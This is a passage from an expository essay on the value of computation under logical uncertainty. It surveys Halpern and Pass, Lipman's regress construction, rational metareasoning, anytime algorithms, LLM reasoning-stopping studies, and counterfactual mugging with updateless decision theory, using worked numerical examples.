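Suppose the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Without any digits, it has one chance in 2²⁰ of opening the safe, so its best program is worth about 95 cents. With the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is certain to get the $1,000,000, so the hint is worth almost the whole prize. Each digit up to the twentieth doubles the chance of success, so the best program is worth about $977 with 10 digits and $500,000 with 19. Digits after the twentieth add nothing, because the agent already has time to finish the search.

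Halpern and Pass define the *value of computational information* as

Σ_q Pr(q) · sup_M EU(M | q) − sup_M EU(M)

where q ranges over the possible pieces of information and EU(M) is the expected utility of program M. "Sup" is the highest value that the available programs reach or approach, since an infinite list may not have a best program. This is the formula for the value of computation from the first section, with programs in place of actions.

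The information can also be about a program. Suppose a right answer in the quiz is worth 10 units of utility, passing is worth 1, and a program that misses a deadline of 2²⁰ steps forfeits those 10 units. If the agent has credence 2/3 that a perfectly accurate program will meet the deadline, the program is worth 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7. If the number in the quiz is equally likely to be prime or not, and the agent's present methods do little better than passing, an offer to name a program that is always right and always on time is worth nearly 9. If the number is random, the offer is worth much less because always answering "not prime" already does well.

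The formula assumes that the agent picks its program after it gets the information, and leaves out the cost of working out how to use what it has learned. This omission matters if the information is hard to use. Suppose the agent wins $100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant sends it the product of two large primes and will reveal the winning number if the agent replies with the factors. A correct reply leads to information worth $99, but if factoring the product costs more than that, the conversation is worth nothing. Halpern and Pass therefore use a second measure for conversations, in which the agent has to choose one program in advance to ask the questions, interpret the replies and act.

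### Before or after seeing the number

In standard decision theory, a plan that is best overall is also best for each input that might come up. If it were not, the agent could improve the plan by changing what it does for that input. *Algorithmic Rationality* shows that this fails when computing lowers the agent's utility.

Suppose the agent will see a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. It again gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. Any program that takes more than a moment costs $2, and every real primality test takes longer than that, so testing leaves the agent with nothing. Always saying "not prime" would be right about 97 percent of the time, but it would have to be right 99.9 percent of the time to beat passing. The best program chosen in advance therefore always passes. If the number is prime, a program that just says "prime" earns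 $2. But the agent can't plan to give the right answer for every number without paying the $2 charge, because a program that does so has to test the numbers.

The comparison also gives the agent extra knowledge by assuming that it knows whether a number is prime once it sees the number. If it doesn't know, we can represent its uncertainty with two states, one where the number is prime and one where it is not, weighted by its credences. With credence 0.03 in "prime", the agent should still pass after seeing the number. So in this example, the plan chosen in advance is wrong only by the standards of someone who has already tested the number.

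Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, study a related question in games with several moves. They compare players who commit to a strategy before the game with players who can reconsider at each move. The two approaches agree if players remember everything, but a player whose utility falls as it computes more may rationally choose to forget. Halpern and Pass find that the approaches still agree for such players under natural assumptions.

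### The digit case as a choice of program

The digit case needs only one input, the rule on the blackboard. Its states can be the ten worlds described earlier, each split in two by whether the program finishes in time. Two of the programs are "take the box" and "compute the digit, but take the box if time runs out", and the second is still worth $5 more before costs.

The model passes the first two of the five tests. The agent can have credence 0.1 that the digit is x, and the model requires a forecast of what each program will output and what resources it will use. But it takes these forecasts as given, so it would work the same way if they were bad.

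On the third test, the model does as well as the ten-world model, and it too relies on the modeller to put the relevant arithmetic into the states. The basic model also covers only one-shot decisions. A program can include instructions for responding to partial results, but the agent can't choose again after seeing them.

The model does best on the fourth test. We can represent the host who punishes computing by setting the complexity to 1 for programs that compute the digit and 0 for those that don't, and setting the utility of taking the box to zero when the complexity is 1. The model then correctly ranks taking the box blind above computing first. Because complexity can depend on any feature of a program, the same method can represent many other hosts. It can't represent a host who punishes the agent for how it chose its program, because the model doesn't treat that choice as a computation.

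### The cost of choosing a program

The same omission is the main problem on the fifth test. *Algorithmic Rationality* states openly that its model penalizes players for running a program but not for working out which program is best. Players also already know the penalty for every program. This is reasonable for players who have enough experience with the programs, but an agent facing a new problem may have none.

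Choosing a good program can be harder than the original task. In the quiz with numbers below 2⁴⁰, calculating the expected utility of a single program means summing over about a trillion inputs. The agent could test the number it was given with about a million divisions, since any composite number below 2⁴⁰ has a prime factor no larger than 2²⁰. A shortcut might make the sum manageable, but the agent would have to find it.

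Later research has mostly left this problem open. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that work on metareasoning usually describes the best procedure but neglects how to find it. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes models like Halpern and Pass's, which describe how an agent should best balance accuracy against the computation required, from work on what a computational procedure can implement.

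Halpern and Pass acknowledge the problem and suggest some extensions. The programs could compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions, or the agent could use computation to expand its list of programs. It could also start with a range of credences and narrow the range as it computes. To choose before the range had narrowed to a single number, it would need a rule, such as picking the option with the best worst case. If the agent's credence that the box is full ranges from 0.4 to 0.95, the box is worth $80 in the worst case, so the agent takes the $100.

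If choosing a program also takes computation, the agent faces the regress that Schwarz raised, in which choosing a method always requires another method. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin points out that people in daily life stop at some finite point, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

### Lipman's alternating construction

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) tries to show that the regress does not undermine this kind of model. He argues that agents choose what seems best to them, however mistaken they are about their options. The modeller's task is to describe how the options look to the agent, including every option to think further.

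His example is close to the digit case. An agent chooses between $100 and an amount set by a rule, such as $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The construction starts with these two actions and a set of states that represent the agent's doubts about them. It then adds options and doubts in turn.

1. The agent can compute. A *computation* gives a result that depends on the state, so seeing the result rules out every state in which it would have been different. If the number is not prime, the states where it is prime were inconsistent all along, and a good enough computation eliminates them.
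2. The new options are *decision procedures*. A procedure starts with an action or a computation, and after each possible result it specifies another action or computation.
3. The agent has doubts about these procedures. For example, it may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. Lipman adds states to represent these doubts.
4. The agent can investigate the new doubts, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms. This adds more procedures, which bring more doubts, and so on.

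At each stage, the agent's view of its earlier options stays the same. Lipman asks whether the process ever reaches a *fixed point*, where the options include every available way of investigating the agent's doubts, and the states represent every doubt about those options.

Lipman argues that without some limit on computations, a set of states cannot represent every doubt about the procedures. There are always more ways to divide a set of states in two than there are states, so if each division counted as a computation, there would always be more procedures than states. He therefore limits how many levels of doubt a single computation can investigate, although the limit may be an infinite number.

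### Why infinitely many stages may not be enough

Stage 0 consists of the actions, stage 1 of the procedures for investigating doubts about them, and so on. Combining all the finite stages does not produce a fixed point. A procedure that investigates a doubt from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and never stops is missing from the combined list, because each finite stage covers only finitely many levels of doubt. That procedure becomes available once the agent can investigate all the levels together.

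Requiring procedures to be short does not necessarily help. For example, a procedure could run a computation that can return any whole number n, then run another that investigates level n. This procedure takes at most two steps, but again no finite stage includes it. The finite stages are enough if every computation has finitely many possible results, the number of steps has a fixed limit, and each computation investigates finitely many levels. An agent with a small screen and a deadline would probably meet the first two conditions.

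For other agents, Lipman continues past the finite stages. Stage ω combines them, and stage ω + 1 adds the procedures that were missing. These give the agent new doubts, and the construction continues. Lipman proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point.

A simple case shows why. Suppose every result is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and each computation investigates finitely many levels. There are then only countably many possible results, so we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any sequence of results in a procedure is finite, so the procedure has countably many branches and investigates countably many levels in total. At the first stage that has uncountably many stages before it, any countable collection of earlier stages lies entirely below some other earlier stage. Every procedure that the agent could use at this stage was therefore already available at an earlier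 one, so the stage adds no new options and hence no new doubts.

Lipman's general theorem uses the *cofinality* of a stage, which is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier stages whose limit is that stage. The cofinality of ω is countable, so a procedure with countably many branches can reach ω. The construction closes at any stage whose cofinality is greater than both the number of branches a procedure can have and the limit on the levels a computation can investigate, and such a stage always exists.

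### What the theorem gives an agent

The theorem shows that a model can include all the agent's options for thinking and all its doubts about them without an infinite regress. We can then assume that the agent chooses the option it considers best and still describe its rationality as limited. This answers the objection that such models are inconsistent because they assume perfect choice one level up. Only the modeller has to work through the stages, not the agent.

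Lipman's theorem does not give the agent a way to choose. Lipman notes that his proof doesn't show how to construct the options, states and utilities for a particular problem. The theorem also takes the agent's initial perceptions as given. An agent that has, for no good reason, credence 0.91 that the box is empty will take the $100, and the theorem applies to it just as it applies to an agent with credence 0.1. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve all the agent's doubts about that procedure.

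Lipman regards the source of these perceptions as an important open problem, partly because they can depend on how someone presents the choice. Suppose an agent has a list of 45,000 strategies, and one is always better than the first. The agent will probably notice this if the better one is listed second, but may well choose the worse one if the better one is listed 20,000th.

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that Lipman's fixed point describes a problem that limited agents actually face. An agent choosing how much to save can also ask how to make that choice, but solving each further level of the problem soon takes more effort than it is worth. Thorstad also objects to judging everything by the best option at the highest level. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs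 10 cents, but it costs 5. Because checking takes effort, it may be sensible to let most quick answers through unchecked, but Thorstad's point is that this does not make the answer "10 cents" rational.

Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. An action is rational if it has at least as much expected utility as any other action, and a way of deliberating is rational if it does at least as well as any other, once we include its costs. Agents face only the levels at which they can make choices, probably the first few, and they don't have to solve these together. This avoids the infinite construction, but it still needs a theory of credences about logical facts, because separating the levels does not determine which credences to use. Suppose computing the digit costs $15 and the box is in fact empty. The agent is right not to compute. Taking the box is also right by the agent's own credences,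 but wrong by those of an omniscient agent.

Some philosophers think the agent should stop deliberating once it has an option that is good enough. Thorstad answers that setting the standard for "good enough" is another decision the agent could deliberate about. Lin instead lets the agent stop when deliberating further about how to decide is no longer clearly better than acting.

In the digit case, the agent can use a short calculation to decide whether to stop deliberating. By its own credences, knowing the digit is worth only $10 to it, so no amount of thinking can be worth more, including thinking about which program to run. If a minute of its time is worth more than $10, it should take the box without considering which program to run.

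## Choosing one computation at a time

An agent that can gain at most $10 from knowing a digit should not spend $15 thinking about it, but this limit does not determine what it should compute when thinking costs less than $10. Halpern and Pass's agent chooses a whole program in advance, while an agent using *rational metareasoning* chooses one computation at a time. It treats each computation as an action, estimates how the result might change its decision, and continues as long as it expects the gain to exceed the cost.

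I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program this way in 1968. The computer scientists Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the 1980s.

### Searching where the move might change

A game-playing program compares its moves by examining positions they could lead to. Let α be the estimated value of the move that currently looks best, and let p(x) be the probability density of another move's estimate after some further search. The expected gain from that search, according to Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, is

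∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, taken over values of x above α.

Results below α, the value of the current best move, add nothing because the program would play the same move anyway. Suppose the best move is worth 10 and a rival is worth 8. If a search has a one in four chance of raising the rival to 12 and otherwise leaves it below 10, the search is worth ¼ × 2, or half a point. Searching the best move is also valuable because it might reveal that the move is worse than the runner-up.

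Russell's program repeatedly runs the search with the highest expected net gain, and makes its move when no search has a positive one. He tested it in Othello against *alpha-beta*, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. When alpha-beta looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games and lost two. It examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323.

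To use the formula, the program needs p before it searches. Russell estimated p from statistics on how the value of an Othello position compares with the values of the positions that follow it, and he tabulated the standard curves in advance. The program could then estimate the value of a search quickly enough for the estimate to be worth making.

The method also assumes that the program will make its move immediately after its next search. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald call this single-step assumption "untenable in general", although their Othello program used it and beat alpha-beta. A small change to the digit case shows what can go wrong.

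### Two checks on the digit

Suppose the agent has no exact program, but for $1 it can run a randomised check that prints "x" or "not x". The check is right 80 percent of the time whatever the digit is, and errors in separate runs are independent.

| Results so far | Probability | Credence that the digit is x | Value of the box | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.10 | $180 | Box |
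| "Not x" | 0.74 | 0.03 | $195 | Box |
| "x" | 0.26 | 0.31 | $138 | Box |
| "x", then "not x" | 0.16 | 0.10 | $180 | Box |
| "x", then "x" | 0.10 | 0.64 | $72 | $100 |

A single check never changes the choice, so its value is zero. If two checks both print "x", the box is worth $72, and the agent gains $28 by taking the $100 instead. This happens one time in ten, so the pair of checks is worth $2.80. Running both every time costs $2, for a net gain of 80 cents. Running the second only if the first prints "x" costs $1.26 on average, which raises the net gain to $1.54.

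An agent that looks only one step ahead expects to lose $1 on the first check, so it takes the box without checking. If it already had a first result of "x", it would pay for the second check, which would then have a 38 percent chance of gaining $28.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the mistake by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement from running it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. By this definition, the first check is worth $1.54 if the agent can run at most two.

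With no limit on the number of checks, the agent can do better still. After two results of "x" it has credence 0.64 that the digit is x, and a third check is worth about $16 because it might send the agent back to the box. The best plan is to keep checking until "not x" leads by two or "x" leads by five. In both cases the agent is more than 99 percent sure. This plan uses 3.75 checks on average and nets about $5.54. If an exact program is available for $4, the agent should prefer it, because it would net $6.

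### A decision problem about computations

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) state the general problem in *Selecting Computations*. The agent has k actions with unknown utilities U₁, …, U_k and a list of computations with unknown results. A joint probability distribution covers the utilities and results. Each computation reduces the agent's total utility by c.

The agent's state s is the list of results it has seen. It can run another computation, which takes it to a new state with a probability that depends on the results so far. Or it can stop and take the action with the highest expected utility, where μᵢ(s) is the expected utility of action i in state s. If a plan runs N computations and stops in state S_N, its value is

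E[maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N) − cN].

Both N and S_N depend on how the computations turn out. A problem of this form, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is a *Markov decision process*, and standard methods can solve it. The model assumes that running a computation does not change the actions' utilities, so it does not cover a host who empties the box if the agent computes.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best plan runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of one computation. In the digit case, perfect information is worth $10 and a check costs $1, so the best plan averages at most ten checks.

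The limit applies only to the average. The lead in the digit case can go back and forth for a long time, so the agent will occasionally run more than ten checks and use more computation than the answer was ever worth to it. Continuing is still reasonable at each step, because the earlier checks can't be undone and the next one is still worth running. Hay and colleagues give a similar example to refute the idea that a rational agent never uses more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. They also prove that the best plan eventually stops with probability 1.

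Two of their theorems concern the rule that looks one step ahead. If this rule recommends a computation, the best plan also continues computing, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. If the rule recommends stopping now and in every state the agent could later reach, the best plan also stops now.

The second theorem limits the number of simulations an agent should run in some cases. Suppose one action succeeds with known probability m, and another has an unknown success rate, with every rate equally likely at first. Each simulation of the second action reduces the agent's utility by c, where success is worth 1. An agent following the best plan never runs more than m(1 − m)/c − 3 simulations. If m is one half and c is 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations.

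### Why computations cannot be rated separately

Hay and colleagues show that an agent choosing computations cannot rely on giving each action a score based only on what it knows about that action and always investigating the one with the highest score. This method works for some *bandit problems*, in which a player learns about slot machines by playing them for money.

In their example, with the payoffs scaled up to dollars, the first option is equally likely to gain or lose $150, and the second is equally likely to pay $25 or $175. The agent can spend $20 per option to find out what it pays. If these are the only options, the agent should start with the first, which gives it $105 on average after costs, compared with $101.25 if it starts with the second. If a third option pays $100 for certain, starting with the second gives it $120 on average and starting with the first gives it $113.75.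 The order reverses even though the agent has learned nothing new about either of the first two options.

Another drawback of bandit methods is that they neglect actions that look poor but might turn out well. They are designed for a player who loses money on bad machines and so should avoid them, but simulating a bad action usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop simulating and act.

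Hay and colleagues propose a compromise between looking one step ahead and solving the whole problem. Their *blinkered* rule evaluates any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. In the digit case every check is about the box, so the blinkered rule finds the best plan. They tested it on problems with 25 actions of unknown success rate, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties for computing. Its total loss, from poor choices and simulation penalties, was lower than that of every other method tested. The one-step rule soon got stuck at points where no single simulation could change its choice.

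They also tried the approach on 9 × 9 Go. They had no probabilities to start from, so they used upper bounds on the value of a simulation that hold for any distribution of results within a fixed range. They modified the Go program Pachi to use these bounds to choose which moves to simulate and when to stop, and to save unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against a version that used a bandit method throughout.

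### Programs that can stop at any time

Some programs give a rough answer early and improve it as they run. A *performance profile* describes how good the answer is likely to be after each amount of time. With this profile, an agent can choose when to stop without considering every possible intermediate result.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a system that has to decide whether to treat an intensive-care patient for some condition. The more precise its estimate of the condition's probability, the better its decision, but the patient may get worse while it computes. Horvitz multiplies the value of a more precise estimate by a discount for the delay and looks for the time when the product is highest.

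He compares two methods. One estimates the probability by random simulation, which starts slowly but eventually becomes precise. The other leaves out less important parts of the medical model, so it improves quickly at first and then levels off. His curves have no numbers, but the following figures have the same shape.

| Method and time | Value without delay | Patient loses 5% a minute | Patient loses 30% a minute |
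|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, 1 minute | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| Simplified model, 4 minutes | 70 | 57 | 17 |
| Simulation, 1 minute | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Simulation, 4 minutes | 85 | 69 | 20 |
| Simulation, 8 minutes | 95 | 63 | 5 |

The system should simulate for four minutes if the patient is fairly stable, and use the simplified model for one minute if the patient is deteriorating fast. Horvitz notes that a stored default rule may be better than either under extreme time pressure.

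A profile is less useful for an exact calculation of the digit. A program that computes the square root of 2 one digit at a time gives no information about the 10,000th digit until it gets there, so its profile is flat until the last step, when it jumps to certainty. If the whole run costs $4, it is worth $6 after costs, but each step before the last is worth nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would never start. The agent has to treat the run as a single computation, which means it needs to know in advance roughly how long the run will take.

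### Thinking ahead

So far the agent thinks and then makes one choice. It may also have to commit to something now and decide which later choices to think through first. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) models this with an investment that leads to one of two situations. In each, the investor can choose a safe option with a known return or a risky one whose return may be high or low.

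Suppose the two situations are equally likely and arise one period after the investment. The safe option pays $100. The risky option pays either $200, with credence 0.6, or nothing, independently in each situation. Each period of thinking about a situation has an even chance of revealing what the risky option pays there. A dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

| Plan | Value if investing costs $80 | Value if investing costs $50 |
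|---|---|---|
| Invest and never think | $28.00 | $58.00 |
| Invest, then think about whichever situation arises | $50.91 | $80.91 |
| Think about one situation, and about the other only if the news is bad, then invest | $53.39 | $79.67 |
| Think about both, then invest | $52.89 | $77.69 |

The investment pays for itself even if the investor always takes the safe option, so thinking ahead cannot change the decision to invest and helps only with timing. An investor that has already thought about a situation can act as soon as it arises, which shortens the wait between paying for the investment and collecting the return. But thinking first delays the whole project, and this delay costs more when the project is more profitable. The investor should therefore invest immediately if the investment costs $50. If it costs $80, the investor should think about one situation first, and stop thinking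 if it learns that the risky option pays $200.

Bolton and Faure-Grimaud think this explains why people settle for a plan that is good enough. After good news, the investor loses more by waiting, so she stops planning and collects the payoff. They also find that an investor who plans ahead should begin with the more likely situation or the easier problem, and that quick thinkers leave more of their thinking until later. An investor who faces very many future decisions does best to act on a guess and think about each problem when it comes up. They offer this as one answer to the regress of deciding how to decide.

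The model gives the agent the same chance of success in every period, however often it has already failed. This keeps the mathematics simple, but an agent that has thought about a problem for fifty periods without success should probably conclude that the problem is hard.

### Where the forecasts come from

All these methods need credences about the results of computations the agent has not run. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, define the expected value of a computation in terms of how likely it is to lead to each possible new set of probabilities for the relevant claims. They suggest that a system could learn these likelihoods from experience and use idle time to study records of its past problem-solving. Russell's Othello statistics are an example. In the digit case and in Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, these likelihoods are stipulated.

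An agent can lose money if it misjudges how accurate its checks are. Suppose the check on the digit is right only 60 percent of the time, but the agent believes it is right 80 percent of the time. Two checks now both return "x" 18 percent of the time. The box is still worth $160 when they do, but the agent gives it up for $100. The plan that seemed to earn $1.54 loses $12.22 on average, counting the price of the checks. Errors shared by the two checks would also make the plan worse, because a second "x" would then add less evidence than the agent thinks.

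A representation of logical uncertainty could supply the forecasts if it gave joint credences to the digit and the check's output. The ten-world model can do this once we split each world by the check's possible results. The check is randomised, so its 80 percent accuracy is an ordinary chance, and only the credence of 0.1 concerns a logical fact. The modeller still has to provide both numbers. Awareness structures and step-counting logics cannot supply a credence in the digit between 0 and 1.

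Logical inductors come closest to generating the forecasts themselves, but the known algorithm would take far longer to forecast the check's result than to run the check. The most practical source of forecasts is probably a record of how similar computations turned out, with a few impossible worlds to represent the resulting credences. The agent then needs a way to decide which computations are similar, the same problem MacFie found in scoring credences about digits.

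The agent must also be able to use the forecasts without too much computation. Even with one action of known value and one of unknown value, the time Hay and colleagues' method takes to find the best plan grows with the square of 1/c, where c is the penalty for each simulation, so halving c makes planning take about four times as long. They recommend planning this way only when simulations are resource-intensive or the decision is critical. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) raises the same concern about software agents that look up documents, which may use more resources estimating the value of another search than they save by skipping it.

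### Language models that learn when to stop

Language models now provide plenty of records to learn from. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. Its length is measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A common way to use fewer tokens is to stop when the model's confidence in its current answer seems high enough.

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) proves that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can be worse than the best stopping rule by an arbitrarily large factor. In a simple version of the proof, a model has only a 1 percent chance of being right if it answers now. In half the cases, one more token would make it certainly right, and in the other half, nine more tokens would leave it certainly wrong. A right answer scores 1, and each extra token subtracts 0.1. The best rule continues only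 in the first kind of case and scores 0.455 on average. A rule based only on confidence has to treat both kinds alike, so it scores at most 0.01 on average.

Their own method compares stopping with continuing. They had a model solve about 40,000 mathematics problems, interrupted it after every paragraph, and recorded whether its answer at that point was right. They then trained a small add-on to choose when to stop, rewarding right answers and penalizing each token used. With a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the add-on cut the average length on grade-school problems from 1,219 tokens to 496, while accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.0 percent. On harder competition problems from the AIME, it cut tokens by only 7 percent, and accuracy fell from 48.0 to 47.1 percent. This is roughly what one would hope for, since extra reasoning helps more on hard problems.

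Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, directly measured the value of continuing to reason. They stopped two small models every 256 tokens on 1,819 mathematics problems and compared the answer at each stop with the answers after four separate 256-token continuations. For Qwen3-8B, a continuation corrected a wrong answer 26.6 percent of the time and made a right one wrong 1.4 percent of the time. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 18.9 and 1.9 percent.

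Going by Qwen3's averages, continuing to reason raises accuracy only if the current answer has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Below that, further reasoning does harm even if we ignore the time and compute it takes. This is consistent with Good's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent will choose the action that is best according to its new credences, but the model gives whatever answer its longer reasoning leads to.

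Chu and colleagues then tested several rules for dividing a fixed token budget among 372 new problems, scoring each by its average accuracy as the tokens were used. One rule estimated how likely each current answer was to be wrong and otherwise used only average rates of correction and damage. It beat taking the problems in turn by 1.8 percent for Qwen3 and 1.6 percent for DeepSeek. Rules that also predicted whether more reasoning would fix the particular error added little. The best of them gained a further 0.7 percent for DeepSeek, with no reliable gain for Qwen3.

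Some signals weren't useful enough to justify the computation they required. One rule compared the answers from four parallel attempts at each problem. When Chu and colleagues penalized the rule for the extra attempts, its score for DeepSeek fell from 0.819 to 0.672.

They also tested how much is lost by looking only one step ahead. On groups of four problems, they compared a one-step rule, which used perfect information about what the next 256 tokens would achieve, with the best possible plan over all the remaining steps. The one-step rule scored 0.820 against the full plan's 0.902 for Qwen3, and 0.791 against 0.854 for DeepSeek. As with the two checks on the digit, some computations were worth running only because of what the agent could compute next.

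## Choosing a policy before learning logical facts

Hay and colleagues' method for choosing computations one at a time doesn't cover the host who empties the box for any agent that computes the digit. That case is easy, because the agent can avoid the penalty by not computing. A harder case is a predictor who pays the agent according to what the agent would do with the answer, whether or not it computes the digit.

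### A free computation that loses $4,950

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described *counterfactual mugging*, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to ask an agent for money. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov then replaced the coin with a *logical coin*, the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which the predictor computes. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The agent knows these rules in advance and has credence 0.5 that the digit is odd.

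| Plan | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compute the digit, then do what looks best | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the money. An agent that has computed the digit refuses, because it can't get the $10,000 and paying would only lose $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have foreseen this refusal and kept the $10,000. An agent that computes first therefore expects to gain nothing, while one that commits to paying expects to gain $4,950. An agent that merely avoids computing the digit may still refuse, because the request reveals that the digit is even.

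The agent pays nothing for the computation, yet choosing after it is worth $4,950 less than committing before it. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that getting the information doesn't change the bet. In the theorem, the payoff u(a, h) depends only on the agent's action and the true hypothesis, so the agent can pick the best action for each result separately. Here the payoff when the digit is odd depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. Similarly, the government in Ahmed and Salow's example can set each state's taxes separately without loss only if taxes in one state don't affect revenue in another.

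Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, argues that this structure is common in ordinary life. Someone who sometimes has a secret may do well to say "no comment" even when they have nothing to hide, so that the same answer reveals nothing when they do. When there is no secret, this answer has a small social downside and no benefit. Garrabrant thinks the same structure is central to poker.

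### Choosing by earlier credences

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, also from 2009, has an agent do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out two versions. Let π\*(o) be the agent's action after observation o, and let E be an expectation based on its starting credences. The first version chooses each action separately:

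π\*(o) = the action a with the highest E[u | π\*(o) = a]

The agent doesn't assume that o has happened. It asks only how good it would be, by its starting credences, to be an agent that responds to o with a. The second version chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = the policy π with the highest E[u | π\* = π]

Both versions pay when the logical coin is even, but they can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and presses again after hearing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing for one of each. If the agent assigns probability 0.7 to choosing red on the other try, the first version values red at $3.50 and green at $3, so it presses red. The second version compares whole policies and presses green both times.

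An updateless agent can still use evidence. In another of Demski and colleagues' examples, the predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and on tails gives $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. Every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12, so a policy of paying loses about 83 cents on average.

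If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those ten heads, the agent should refuse. But if the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay, as it would with a fair coin. The agent ignores the practice tosses only when the predictor's response doesn't depend on them.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* applies the same idea to logical facts. An agent that cannot yet compute the digit has to write the program that will face the predictor. The program will have plenty of computing power, so the agent only has to decide whether it should pay if asked. Choosing to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that bets on digits at even odds should accept, so it should write a program that still pays after proving that the digit is even, even if that fact has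 become as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

One reader asked Nesov whether an agent should also pay if the predictor's "coin" is whether 0 is even. Under the updateless rule, the agent should pay if its starting credence in "even" is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. An agent that starts out knowing basic arithmetic should therefore refuse to pay over 0 but pay over the remote digit. An agent that starts out knowing nothing should pay in both cases, and it might also accept some very bad bargains.

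### The branch that arithmetic rules out

The 10,001st digit of pi is 5, so a predictor that uses that digit also has to work out whether the agent would pay in the impossible case where the digit is even. In Nesov's method, the predictor edits the agent's program, replacing every calculation of whether the digit is odd or even with the answer "even", then runs the edited program to see whether it pays. The edited program contains no contradiction because it no longer calculates the true answer.

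This works well for a fact that enters the program in one place. But a fact like "1 is odd" would affect nearly everything the program does. One reply to Nesov argues that "what you would do if 1 was even" has no objective answer. The result depends on how the predictor edits the program. Nesov agrees that the editing is much harder in such cases but sees only a difference of degree.

The predictor could instead tell the agent that the digit is even and see how it responds. This test has a definite result, but the agent can cheat by checking the digit. It can pay if the digit is odd, since it then knows it is only in a test, and refuse if the digit is even. This plan wins $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even, so it is worth $5,000, and a free computation is valuable again.

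Nesov's editing prevents this trick because it also changes the agent's check. Another reply points out that the agent then can't tell whether its calculation printed "even" because the digit is even or because the predictor edited the calculation. The agent should therefore remain unsure of the digit, and would pay without ignoring anything it has learned. However, it must then doubt a calculation it may have every other reason to trust.

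Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested using the length of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, since anything follows from a false assumption. The predictor would believe whichever has the shorter proof. If the agent's program simply pays when asked, the first statement probably has the shorter proof. But if the digit itself has a very short proof, the agent may be unable to make its own behaviour easier to prove than the digit.

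*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* tries scoring each theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test, which resembles Jago's ranking of impossible worlds. This scoring method also runs into problems when the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

Even with a correct account of such claims, the agent might not pay. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* points out that if the agent has seen that the digit is even, the right account presumably won't imply that paying could make it odd. The paper proposes averaging over a series of similar problems, such as one for each successive digit of pi. Paying earns $4,950 on average over the whole series. But if the series includes only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, although the agent faces the same choice. MacFie had similar difficulty deciding which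 class of questions to use for scoring credences.

The representations in earlier sections differ in how they treat the odd branch once the agent has found that the 10,000th digit is 8. In the standard model and in awareness structures, the digit is 8 in every world, so the odd branch always had probability zero and committing to pay was worth −$100 from the start. A step-logic agent can remember that it once didn't know the digit, but it has no probability, not even zero, for the branch it has ruled out.

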